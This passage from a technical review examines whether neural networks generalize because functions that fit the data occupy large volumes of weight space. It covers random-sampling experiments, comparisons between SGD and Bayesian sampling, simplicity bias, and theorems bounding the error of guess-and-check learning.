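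To make the computation feasible, Pakman and colleagues sampled only networks with at most five training mistakes and test accuracy within a range of about ten percentage points around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, occasionally letting neighboring walks exchange networks. Each move flipped between three and nine weights. The runs with 300 or 600 images took 274 to 645 hours, with up to 969 million steps per walk.

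For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which applies small gradient updates to continuous weights but uses only ±1 versions of them to compute the network's output. They trained with the full training set at every step (GD) and with small batches (SGD), using Adam with the same learning rate for both. The table shows test accuracy in percent for random sampling, GD and SGD, in that order. All the randomly sampled networks in the table fitted the training set perfectly.

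| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
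| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

If weight settings are counted rather than functions, the typical base network that fits 30 MNIST images has an estimated test accuracy of 28.5 percent, and the typical one that fits 600 has 75 percent. Guessing would score 10 percent, and so would a function drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. Most networks that fit 600 images have therefore done more than memorize them, even though the count does not favor networks that generalize.

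The effects of width and depth were less consistent. Pakman and colleagues report that random networks consistently improved with width, but this held in five of the six comparisons. With 300 Fashion-MNIST images, the wider network scored 62.0 percent and the base network 62.1. The extra convolutional layer raised the random networks' accuracy in three cases and lowered it in three. In the spiral study, depth helped random networks and width hurt them, whereas Peleg and Hein found that depth usually hurt and width made little difference. The effects of network shape apparently depend on the task and the range of sizes.

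### How much the advantage of gradient training shrinks

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. For the base network on MNIST, GD's advantage is 30.2 points with 30 images, 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. All twelve gaps in the table, six for GD and six for SGD, are smaller with 600 images than with 30.

But gradient training is still ahead in every case. Most of the clear narrowing happens between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, four of the twelve gaps widen, though all four increases may be noise. Three are about a point or less, while the accuracy of the trained networks typically varies by several points between runs. The largest is in the GD gap for the deeper network on MNIST, which rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points, with a spread of 5.8 points at 300 images and 4.3 at 600.

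A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods get better, because neither can exceed 100 percent. If two methods score 50 and 75 percent, and later 90 and 95, the gap falls from 25 points to five, but the first method still makes twice as many mistakes as the second. The next table therefore divides the test error of random sampling by that of GD.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
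|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

By this measure, GD's advantage grows on MNIST and shrinks on Fashion-MNIST for all three networks. With SGD instead of GD, the ratio for the base network on MNIST falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

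Other measures favor Pakman and colleagues' reading. On MNIST, the base network's random samples achieve 38 percent of GD's improvement over guessing with 30 images and 83 percent with 600. Volume therefore accounts for more of the accuracy as the data grows, even though random networks make more than twice as many mistakes as GD. The share of improvement is more relevant to whether a typical network that fits the data is useless, while the ratio of errors is more relevant to whether training adds a bias beyond volume.

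Neither measure shows how unusual the trained networks are among all the networks that fit. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak becomes sharper with more data, so a network at the same distance from it is rarer. Near a peak at Q*, log g falls by roughly k(Q − Q*)²/2, where k measures the sharpness. For the base network on MNIST, the squared gap is five times smaller with 600 images than with 30. If this formula held as far from the peak as the trained networks are, and k grew by more than a factor of five, GD would reach rarer networks with 600 images than with 30, despite the smaller gap.

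For the base network with 300 MNIST images, the estimates cover test accuracies from 62.0 to 71.9 percent, while gradient descent reached 83.2 percent. They therefore don't directly measure how rare networks that accurate are. The density falls steeply on both sides of its peak, which suggests that such networks are extremely rare, yet training finds them routinely. In this case, even a count weighted by volume would be a poor guide to what training produces.

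### Why the amount of data doesn't settle the disagreement

The training sets in the experiments of Yang and colleagues ranged from 40 to 2,500 examples, although Pakman and colleagues describe these experiments as using large samples. Random networks performed far better with 40 spiral points, only slightly more than the 32 images in Peleg and Hein's largest standard tests. This comparison isn't decisive, because 40 points in a plane may cover a spiral much better than 32 images cover the variety of handwritten digits.

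The two MNIST results are easier to compare because both involve all ten digits. With 250 images, Yang and colleagues found 76 percent for random networks and 68 percent for SGD. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues found 66.6 to 70.5 percent for random networks and 77.0 to 84.1 percent for trained ones. The training sets are almost the same size, so something other than the amount of data must explain why the order is reversed.

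Yang and colleagues compared networks with equal training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues included every network with no training mistakes, however narrow its margins. In Yang and colleagues' MNIST test, the accuracy of random networks rose as the loss fell, so including high-loss networks would probably lower the average. Peleg and Hein could not find enough low-loss random networks to compare with fully trained ones. Wang-Landau methods can reach the low-loss region, where Yang and colleagues' results favor the random networks. If the difference in loss were the whole explanation, much of SGD's advantage would come from continuing to lower the loss after fitting the data. But Peleg and Hein also found SGD ahead at matched losses after a single pass through the data, so equal loss doesn't always remove the advantage.

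The networks also differed in size. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had only 362 weights for 250 training images, while Pakman and colleagues' base network was about 200 times larger. Yang and colleagues' experiments show that random sampling does best relative to SGD in narrow networks. Sampling the larger network by both loss and accuracy, and with both continuous and binary weights, would help to separate these explanations.

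### Larger datasets and continuous weights

Six hundred images are 1 percent of the MNIST training set. As a rough illustration, suppose that each doubling of the data reduced each method's errors on the base network by the same proportion as the step from 300 to 600 images did. With all 60,000 images, random networks would get about 3.7 percent of the test images wrong and networks trained with GD about 0.9 percent. The gap would be less than three percentage points, but random networks would make about four times as many mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST, the base network trained with GD didn't improve between 300 and 600 images, so by the same calculation random networks would overtake it. Two training-set sizes are too few to tell which pattern would continue.

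Continuous weights could change the comparison in either direction. Mele and colleagues note that even a single-layer network is much harder to train with binary weights than with continuous ones, so BinaryConnect may be a weak substitute for ordinary training, and the gap in normal networks could be larger. Better tuning might also matter, since batch size alone made a difference of almost seven points for the base network on 600 MNIST images (88.5 percent with GD and 81.7 percent with SGD).

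Random networks could improve too, but with continuous weights their results may depend on the range the weights are drawn from. Yang and colleagues found that changing this range within reasonable limits didn't change their results qualitatively. However, they compared networks at the same training loss, and a wider range lets networks with narrow margins reach that loss, so a much wider range could lower the random networks' accuracy.

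## Comparing how often training and random sampling find the same function

Two methods can reach the same average accuracy by finding quite different networks. A closer test of the volume hypothesis is to compare how often training produces each labeling of the test examples with how often a random draw from the networks that fit the training data would. Researchers at Oxford made this comparison with training sets of up to 45,000 examples, far more than guess-and-check or the Wang-Landau walks could handle.

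### The map from weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights determines one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

Even a single unit with one input gives functions unequal shares of parameter space. Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when wx + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, and w and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The unit can compute four functions: always 1, always 0, copy the input, or reverse it. It always outputs 0 if b and w + b are both negative. Half of all draws have a negative b, and in three quarters of those w + b is negative too, so the probability is 3/8. Always outputting 1 also has probability 3/8, while copying and reversing have 1/8 each.

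In larger networks the differences can become enormous, partly because a simple function may leave many weights free to vary. For example, if a rectified unit outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function. A function that needs thousands of precise weights occupies a much smaller volume of weight space.

Algorithmic information theory makes this idea more general. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a program needs K particular bits at the start of a random string and ignores the rest, a fraction 2⁻ᴷ of all random strings will run it. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a related bound to networks:

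P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of f's complexity, since nobody can compute the true value. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. Under the bound, complicated functions can't be common, but simple ones can still be rare. Even a network that computed every function with equal probability would satisfy it, so researchers have to measure the bias toward simple functions.

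### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units, and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of input values, so a function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such strings. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each string appeared.

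The complexity measure was based on Lempel-Ziv compression and roughly counts the distinct patterns needed to build a string, so a string of 128 zeros scores much lower than one produced by coin tosses. All the common functions had low complexity, and the highest probability of any function at a given complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

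The function at rank r, counting from the most common, had a probability close to 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function came up in about 1 percent of draws, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation because ten billion draws can show only about the first ten orders of magnitude.

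Under the formula, the ten billion most common functions together have only about a quarter of the total probability, so it does not imply that most random networks compute simple functions. Each complicated function is extremely rare, but there are so many of them that together they have a large share of the probability.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also estimated the probability that a network with random weights would match every label in a two-class training set of 10,000 images. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. SGD can fit both real and random labels, but random weights are far more likely to fit the real ones.

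A theorem from learning theory converts this probability into an upper limit on the average test error of random networks that fit the training data. For a convolutional network, the limit was 13.4 percent on MNIST and 48.5 percent on CIFAR-10, while trained networks had test errors of 2.3 and 32.0 percent. But the limit applies to trained networks only if SGD picks roughly at random from the networks that fit. The paper tested this assumption on the small seven-input network, using Adam and another SGD variant because plain SGD could not train the network to zero error. The results agreed fairly well with random sampling, but the paper said the question needed much more work.

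### Training the same network a million times

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, carried out a much larger test. Let S be the training set, and let f be one way of labeling a fixed set of test examples. They compared two probabilities:

- P_B(f|S) is the probability that a network labels the test examples as f does, if its weights are drawn at random and it happens to fit S. Guess-and-check would sample from this distribution if it had unlimited time.
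- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random weights and stops as soon as the network gets all of S right.

If training and random sampling always found each function equally often, volume would completely determine how often training finds each function. This is close to the strong Bayesian version of the volume hypothesis, applied to functions instead of individual settings of the weights.

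The researchers estimated P_SGD by training the network from new random weights, between 10,000 and a million times for most comparisons, and counting how often each set of test labels came out. The frequency of f estimates the share of starting weights from which training leads to f, the same kind of quantity that Scherlis and Belrose later proposed to estimate for a network's behavior. Counting worked here because the test sets had at most 100 examples and two classes, so the same labels often recurred. Doubling the size of the test set would roughly square the number of runs needed.

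Randomly drawn networks would never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers used a Gaussian process to estimate P_B. Each output of a very wide random network is a sum of many small contributions, which makes it approximately Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any group of images have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariances depend on the network's design and the spread of its weights, and they determine how much knowing the output for one image helps predict the output for another. Once the outputs on the training images are fixed, standard formulas give the distribution of outputs on the test images, from which researchers can sample test labels without drawing or training any networks.

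In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units classified MNIST digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label the test images, and random guessing would give an average error of 50 percent. Over a million samples from each method, the average test error was 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process and 1.88 percent for SGD.

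SGD and random sampling found mostly the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of each sample, and the probabilities the two methods gave them typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

These results give a rough value for r, the factor by which each wrong answer reduced a function's volume in the earlier ten-input example. An average error of 1.61 percent corresponds to r ≈ 61, so a function that got all 100 images wrong would have less than 10⁻¹⁷⁸ of the correct function's volume. The real factor varies a lot between images, but Mingard and colleagues also estimated that the probabilities of functions that fit the training set span hundreds of orders of magnitude.

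However, the 913 matching functions are weaker evidence than they seem. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so they could estimate a function's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its individual mistakes. If both methods misclassify the same few digits at the same rates, they will therefore agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions. The comparison also covers only the most common functions. Nobody can train enough networks to measure how often SGD finds a function with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, and the researchers say they can only conjecture that the agreement extends that far.

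The correlation also appeared with Fashion-MNIST, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere, and with four variants of SGD. On the radar data, the error rate was 4.59 percent for trained networks and 5.41 percent for the Gaussian process. On MNIST, agreement improved greatly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. This is consistent with Pakman and colleagues' proposal that more data reduces SGD's advantage over random sampling.

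### What the Gaussian process assumes

Real networks have finite width, so the Gaussian process is only an approximation. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked it by drawing ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and recording how they labeled ten MNIST images. The frequencies of the labelings matched the Gaussian process very closely. But ten images have only 1,024 possible labelings, and nobody can repeat the check directly with 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks when they sampled finite networks with a Monte Carlo method.

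Training and random sampling should also agree somewhat when the networks are very wide. In the limit of infinite width and tiny steps, gradient descent behaves like training a linear model, and for linear models it provably samples from the Bayesian distribution. The agreement might be weaker for networks that change their internal features more during training. Theory doesn't fully explain the match, though, because when Mingard and colleagues sampled from this limit of gradient descent, they did not find the functions that made up about a third of SGD's results. They found nearly all of those functions by sampling from the ordinary Gaussian process.

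The main experiment also used a stricter condition than guess-and-check, which requires only correct training labels. Mingard and colleagues trained with squared error and fitted the Gaussian process to outputs of +1 and −1, which excludes most networks that only barely get the labels right. This makes their test similar to Chiang and colleagues' comparison at equal loss. The stricter condition may be one reason random sampling did slightly better than SGD here but much worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Peleg and Hein's main test also differed in having only 16 training images. When Mingard and colleagues used the usual classification loss, they required only correct labels but needed a further approximation, which may be why the correlation, though still strong, was less exact.

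### When training departs from the volumes

Mingard and colleagues attribute the agreement to differences in volume that are usually too large for SGD's own biases to outweigh. Those biases should matter more when the volumes are more similar.

In one test, 20 percent of the MNIST training images were given random labels, which weakens the bias toward functions with few errors. The average test error was 5.80 percent for functions sampled from the Gaussian process and 13.4 percent for trained networks. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3 percent of the random samples but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. The other three quarters or so of the training runs found functions that never appeared in the random sample, so volume predicted the results of training poorly in this case.

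Training settings matter even with correct labels. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 more than doubled the error on MNIST, from 1.13 to 2.67 percent, although the volumes stayed the same. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered the error to 2.14 percent. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is reasonable compared with differences of hundreds of orders of magnitude in volume, but the effects can still matter to someone using the network. They claim that volume explains why large networks generalize at all, and leave open why some training methods generalize better than others.

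### Designs that favor complicated functions

The volumes depend on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* plots the outputs of random two-input networks on a grid as grayscale pictures. Whatever their depth or weight size, networks with rectified units almost always gave smooth pictures, which contain mostly low frequencies. With tanh, sine or Gaussian functions instead, deeper networks and larger weights made the pictures much more complicated, with more high frequencies.

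Scaling up the input to a rectified unit scales up its output without changing the function's shape. A tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1, so large weights turn its gradual slope almost into a step, and later layers can combine many such steps into fine patterns.

Other parts of a network also shift the bias. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer, also kept it low. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while width had no effect. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly repetitive text, and changing its components affected the text's complexity in much the same way.

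The effect of depth is less settled. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that deeper random networks compute more complicated functions, while *Neural Redshift* finds no such effect in ReLU networks. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier proof that depth strengthens one form of simplicity bias in infinitely wide ReLU networks. Random networks also look simpler by some measures than by others. Nearly all the grayscale pictures from ReLU networks were simple, whereas complicated functions had a large share of the probability in the seven-input network. A function can vary smoothly between neighboring points on a grid and still give irregular answers at 128 widely separated inputs.

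Guess-and-check failed to produce networks that generalize when it used the "unbiased learner", an extreme case whose weights directly set the strength of waves of every frequency. Random weights therefore produce something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this model, but the result is practically useless on new data. *Neural Redshift* therefore calls Chiang and colleagues' emphasis on the loss landscape slightly misleading, because what matters is that nearly all settings of an ordinary network's weights compute simple functions.

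A bias toward simple functions can also be wrong for a task. In one task, a network had to add several whole numbers and decide whether the sum, modulo 10, 7 or 4, fell in the lower half of the possible remainders. With a smaller modulus, the answer alternates more often as the sum increases. Networks with rectified units could fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only with modulus 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalized in all three when the researchers scaled the inputs to the units correctly.

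Another task paired handwritten digits with a colored band, and during training both the digit and the color predicted the answer. Networks with a bias toward low complexity relied on the color, and networks with an intermediate bias were best at using the digit. The feature a network used therefore depended on its design.

### Weakening the bias in a single network

Comparing different designs can't isolate simplicity bias, because the designs may differ in other ways too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues instead changed the bias within one design in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They used tanh networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and varied σ, the spread of the starting weights. With σ = 1, the bias toward simple functions was about as strong as with rectified units. With σ = 8 it was weaker, though the simplest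 functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function.

Even a bias that strong was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), adding 100 bits of complexity makes each function about 10²⁴ times less likely, but there are about 10³⁰ times as many of them. A random network is then about a million times more likely to have the higher complexity.

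The researchers trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the network with σ = 1 generalized much better. It most often found functions simpler than the target, while the other network usually found more complicated ones. Both did badly when the target was very complicated. Choosing uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data did no better than guessing.

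Another test excluded every function above a complexity limit, then gradually raised the limit. When functions were chosen uniformly, the error grew steadily as the limit rose. With σ = 1, the error hardly changed once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, because the bias against the added bad solutions was strong enough to largely offset the exponential growth in their number.

A larger σ also affects how training proceeds, so the worse results could have had a cause other than the changed bias. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training without running it. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For m = 64, that is about 4 percent if ε is 0.05 and about one in ten billion if ε is 0.3. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied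 the average by the probability that a random network has that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks for both values of σ, which suggests that the changed bias was a large part of the cause.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the small network an extremely unrealistic setting and never accepted the argument. Mingard and colleagues replied that Gaussian processes, which represent infinitely wide networks, gave very similar results, and that even the small network could express all 2¹²⁸ functions and easily overfit. Two other referees recommended publication. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, increasing σ again made tanh networks generalize worse and made the functions of random networks more complicated, but those systems were too large for the full prediction. Mingard and colleagues also expect SGD to add biases by changing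 a network's internal features, and think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases of this kind.

Volume therefore predicts reasonably well which function training finds in these settings, especially when the labels are correct and the training set is fairly large. But the prediction depends on the architecture and the distribution of starting weights. The tanh networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 had the same architecture and the same 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so counting the functions would have given the same prediction for both.

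## Theorems about randomly drawn networks that fit the data

Experiments on random networks either use small training sets or replace the networks with an approximation. Several groups have instead proved limits on the error of guess-and-check. These theorems are directly relevant to counting arguments because the number of bad functions a network could compute doesn't appear in them.

### A search through about 1/p candidates

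Suppose the training labels come from some target function, and a random draw of the weights computes that function with probability p. Guess-and-check needs 1/p draws on average to find a network that computes the target. It stops at that network or earlier, because the target fits any training set. The draws don't depend on the training data, so we could make them all in advance. Guess-and-check then picks the first network that fits from a list of about 1/p candidates.

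A network that gets a fraction ε of new examples wrong fits n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such network on the list fits is therefore at most about (1/p) · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for ε gives

ε = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

For example, let p be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so that guess-and-check might need 10³⁰ draws. Then ln(1/p) is 69.3, and with δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. With 1,000 training examples, the error is at most about 7 percent. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a careful version that allows for the random length of the list, with constants that raise the bound to 8 percent. Pakman and colleagues credit the argument both to that paper and to earlier work by Berchenko, a member of their group.

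The same limit follows from volumes. Before training, the bad networks have a total volume, or probability, of at most 1. Each fits the n examples with probability below e^(−εn), so on average the bad networks that fit the data have a total volume below e^(−εn). The networks that compute the target always fit, so their volume stays at p. In the example, networks that get at least 20 percent of new examples wrong make up, on average, less than 10⁻⁵⁶ of the volume that fits the data. The number of different bad functions doesn't affect the limit, because their total volume can't exceed 1.

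The strict counting argument corresponds to the special case in which all functions are equally likely. With 10,000 possible inputs and two classes, p would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound would fall below 50 percent only after about 13,900 examples, which is more than the number of inputs. The bound is useful only if random weights produce the target function with probability far above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### A small network inside a large one

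Buzaglo and colleagues show that p can be fairly large because many settings of a big network's weights compute the same simple function. They call the big network the student and assume that a smaller network, the teacher, would label every input correctly. The proof only requires that the teacher exists, so nobody has to find or train it.

Take a student with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, in which every weight has one of four values, including zero. Suppose a teacher with five hidden units gives all the right labels. The student computes the same function if five of its hidden units copy the teacher's weights and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. These conditions fix 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. The other 99,500 weights lead into disconnected units, so they can take any values. At least 4⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰ settings, or about 10⁵⁹⁹⁰⁰, therefore compute the teacher's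 function, and

p ≥ 4⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

This makes ln(1/p) at most 2,079, so about 21,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10 percent with high probability. A guarantee based on all 101,000 weights would require about 1.4 million examples.

The theorem also covers deeper networks if the teacher and student have the same depth. In an ordinary fully connected network, each copied unit must have zero weight on every surplus unit in the layer below, so the number of fixed weights per layer is roughly the teacher's width times the student's width. Fewer parameters need to be fixed if each unit has its own scaling factor, as in some common normalization methods. Setting that factor and the unit's bias to zero switches a surplus unit off, so the number of fixed parameters is the number in the teacher plus two for each unit in the student.

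The result assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, that every weight is drawn uniformly from a finite set that includes zero, and that each unit outputs zero when its input is zero, as rectified units do. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for continuous weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer and for data that lie some distance from the teacher's boundaries.

The redundancy also has to favor simple functions. It does when a computer runs random strings of bits as programs and ignores any bits left over after a program ends, which makes a short program more likely to be drawn than a long one. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if one instead draws uniformly from the same set of valid programs, without leftover bits, because every program is then equally likely.

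Nobody knows how large a teacher for real images would have to be, since no network has reached zero test error on them. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backward from the size of ImageNet and the test errors of real networks to estimate the size their bound requires. To match the 30 percent test error of a ResNet-18 with two-bit weights, the bound needs a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. For a ResNet-50 with an error of 25 percent, the teacher could have only a twentieth as many channels, or about 159,000 weights. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, but it is a strong assumption that one labels every picture correctly. Standard training might not find such a teacher even if it existed.

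The teacher can be imperfect if guess-and-check accepts networks with a few training errors, but the guarantee then requires much more data. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a perfect teacher, about 800 examples guarantee an error below 10 percent. With an imperfect teacher, about 16,000 examples guarantee an error within 10 percentage points of the teacher's.

These theorems show that a training method that generalizes badly must strongly favor a tiny part of the fitting volume. They don't rule out that SGD is such a method, and Liu and colleagues found that plain SGD does generalize badly when it starts from a network that has memorized random labels.

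### Training labels that are wrong

If some training labels are wrong, the target function no longer fits the training set, so guess-and-check could reject it and keep drawing. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to this case. In its networks, every weight, input bit and unit output is 0 or 1. A teacher provides the correct labels, and each label is flipped with probability q.

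The proof constructs a network that fits even the wrong labels. One part of it copies the teacher and another part memorizes which training examples have flipped labels. Two more layers reverse the teacher's answer on those examples. Harel and colleagues prove that the memorizing part needs only about n·H(q) weights, where

H(q) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

is the binary entropy. For 10,000 examples with 10 percent of the labels flipped, this is about 4,700 weights, leaving aside smaller terms. Any record of which labels are wrong needs nearly that many bits.

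Harel and colleagues embed this network in a larger one to show that a random draw fits all n labels with probability at least roughly 2^(−n·H(q)). A network that disagrees with a fraction e of new noisy labels fits them with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is above 1 − 2^(−H(q)), this probability is exponentially smaller than the bound for a random draw, so networks with errors above that limit make up a vanishing share of the fitting volume. For q = 0.1, the limit is about 28 percent. The limit holds even if the mistakes depend on the input.

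Harel and colleagues show that if label mistakes occur at rate q, independently of the input, a typical network's error on new noisy labels is close to 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.1 that is 18 percent, while the teacher would disagree with 10 percent of those labels. Measured against the correct labels, the typical network's error is about 10 percent, the same as the share of training labels that were wrong. This is called tempered overfitting, because the network does worse than the best possible one but much better than guessing. The result limits the error from below as well as above, so fitting the wrong labels does harm these networks.

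The networks need at least 16 layers, and each hidden layer except possibly the last few must be wider than n^(3/4) by some logarithmic factor, where n is the number of examples. For 60,000 examples, n^(3/4) is about 3,800. The networks must also have far fewer units than examples, although they can have many more weights. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that these width and depth requirements may be impractical for real datasets.

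### Continuous weights

Madhow and Wang extend the argument to deep networks of rectified units with continuous weights, drawn uniformly between −M and M. Their main theorems are about predicting numbers, where a network fits the data if each training output is within a tolerance τ of its label. The network's error is the probability that its output on a new input differs from the true value by more than τ. Madhow and Wang prove similar results for classification.

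With continuous weights, exact copies of a small network have zero volume, just as a line has no area. Madhow and Wang therefore let each copied weight vary within a narrow interval. They give the surplus units strongly negative biases and very small weights from the copied units, so the surplus units output zero and their outgoing weights can take any values. They call the resulting large networks "deep lifts" of the small one.

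Let w and d be the width and depth of the small network, W and D those of the large one, and n the number of training examples. The small network has to approximate the true function to within τ/2 on every input. In each layer of the large network, the construction restricts about w·W weights, those that lead from the copied units to all the units in the next layer. Over D layers this makes wWD. Small changes to the weights can grow as they pass through the small network, so the intervals have to shrink roughly exponentially with its depth. Taking the logarithm of the volume turns this into a factor of d. The limit on the error is therefore of order

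wdWD/n,

leaving aside logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000. The large network has about 10 million weights (9.8 million with 784 inputs and 10 outputs). If one could ignore the omitted factors, several hundred thousand examples, far fewer than the number of weights, would be enough for a useful guarantee.

But those factors are large. With M = 1, 784 inputs between −1 and 1, and τ = 0.1, the general form of the theorem replaces 300,000 with about 8 million, before multiplying by a further constant that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs. The theorem is more informative about how the limit grows than about its size. Doubling W doubles the limit, even though it almost quadruples the number of weights. But surplus width still makes the guarantee worse, so the theorem can't explain why wider networks often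 generalize better.

A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, for example, has no close approximation of this kind, because a network of rectified units changes continuously. Madhow and Wang cover such cases by letting the small network be wrong on a small fraction of inputs. If the boundary is a plane, a steep ramp made from two hidden units is enough, and the limit is of order WD/n.

They also allow an adversary to look at all the inputs and change up to m of the training labels by a bounded amount. Guess-and-check then has to fit the false labels as well, but the error is still measured against the true function. The limit becomes

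W(wD + m)d/n,

with the other symbols as before. In the example, 100 false labels raise W(wD + m)d from 300,000 to 600,000.

To prove this, Madhow and Wang add narrow bumps to the small network. Four rectified units can produce an output that is zero except near one value of the first input coordinate, so a bump can make the network fit one false label without changing its output on the other training examples. Madhow and Wang use the bumps only to show that networks fitting the false labels have enough volume, and don't claim that typical random networks contain such bumps.

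This result is much weaker than Harel and colleagues' result when a constant share of labels is wrong. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the term Wdm/n equals 3 in the example, and an error limit of 300 percent is useless because no error can exceed 100 percent. For the binary networks that Harel and colleagues study, a typical network can have an error of about 10 percent when 10 percent of the labels are wrong.

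### When a random network learns nothing from the data

Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check can also fail completely in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a matrix, or table of numbers, from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, but reconstruction is possible because the matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. In a matrix of rank one, all the rows are multiples of a single row.

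The learner represents its answer as a product of several matrices, which act as the layers of a network, optionally with an activation function between layers. The width k is the inner dimension of these matrices, and the depth is the number of matrices. Alexander and colleagues test the result on measurements that the training data alone do not determine.

Their theorem about width keeps the depth and the data fixed. It assumes that the activation function is antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, as with a linear function or tanh. As the width k grows, the probability that guess-and-check achieves any given test loss approaches the probability that a single random draw, made without using the data, achieves it. If the weights are Gaussian, the difference is at most of order 1/√k.

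To see why, suppose that three entries of a two-by-two matrix are known to be 1. If the matrix has rank one, the fourth entry must also be 1. But as the width grows, the entries of a random product become independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth.

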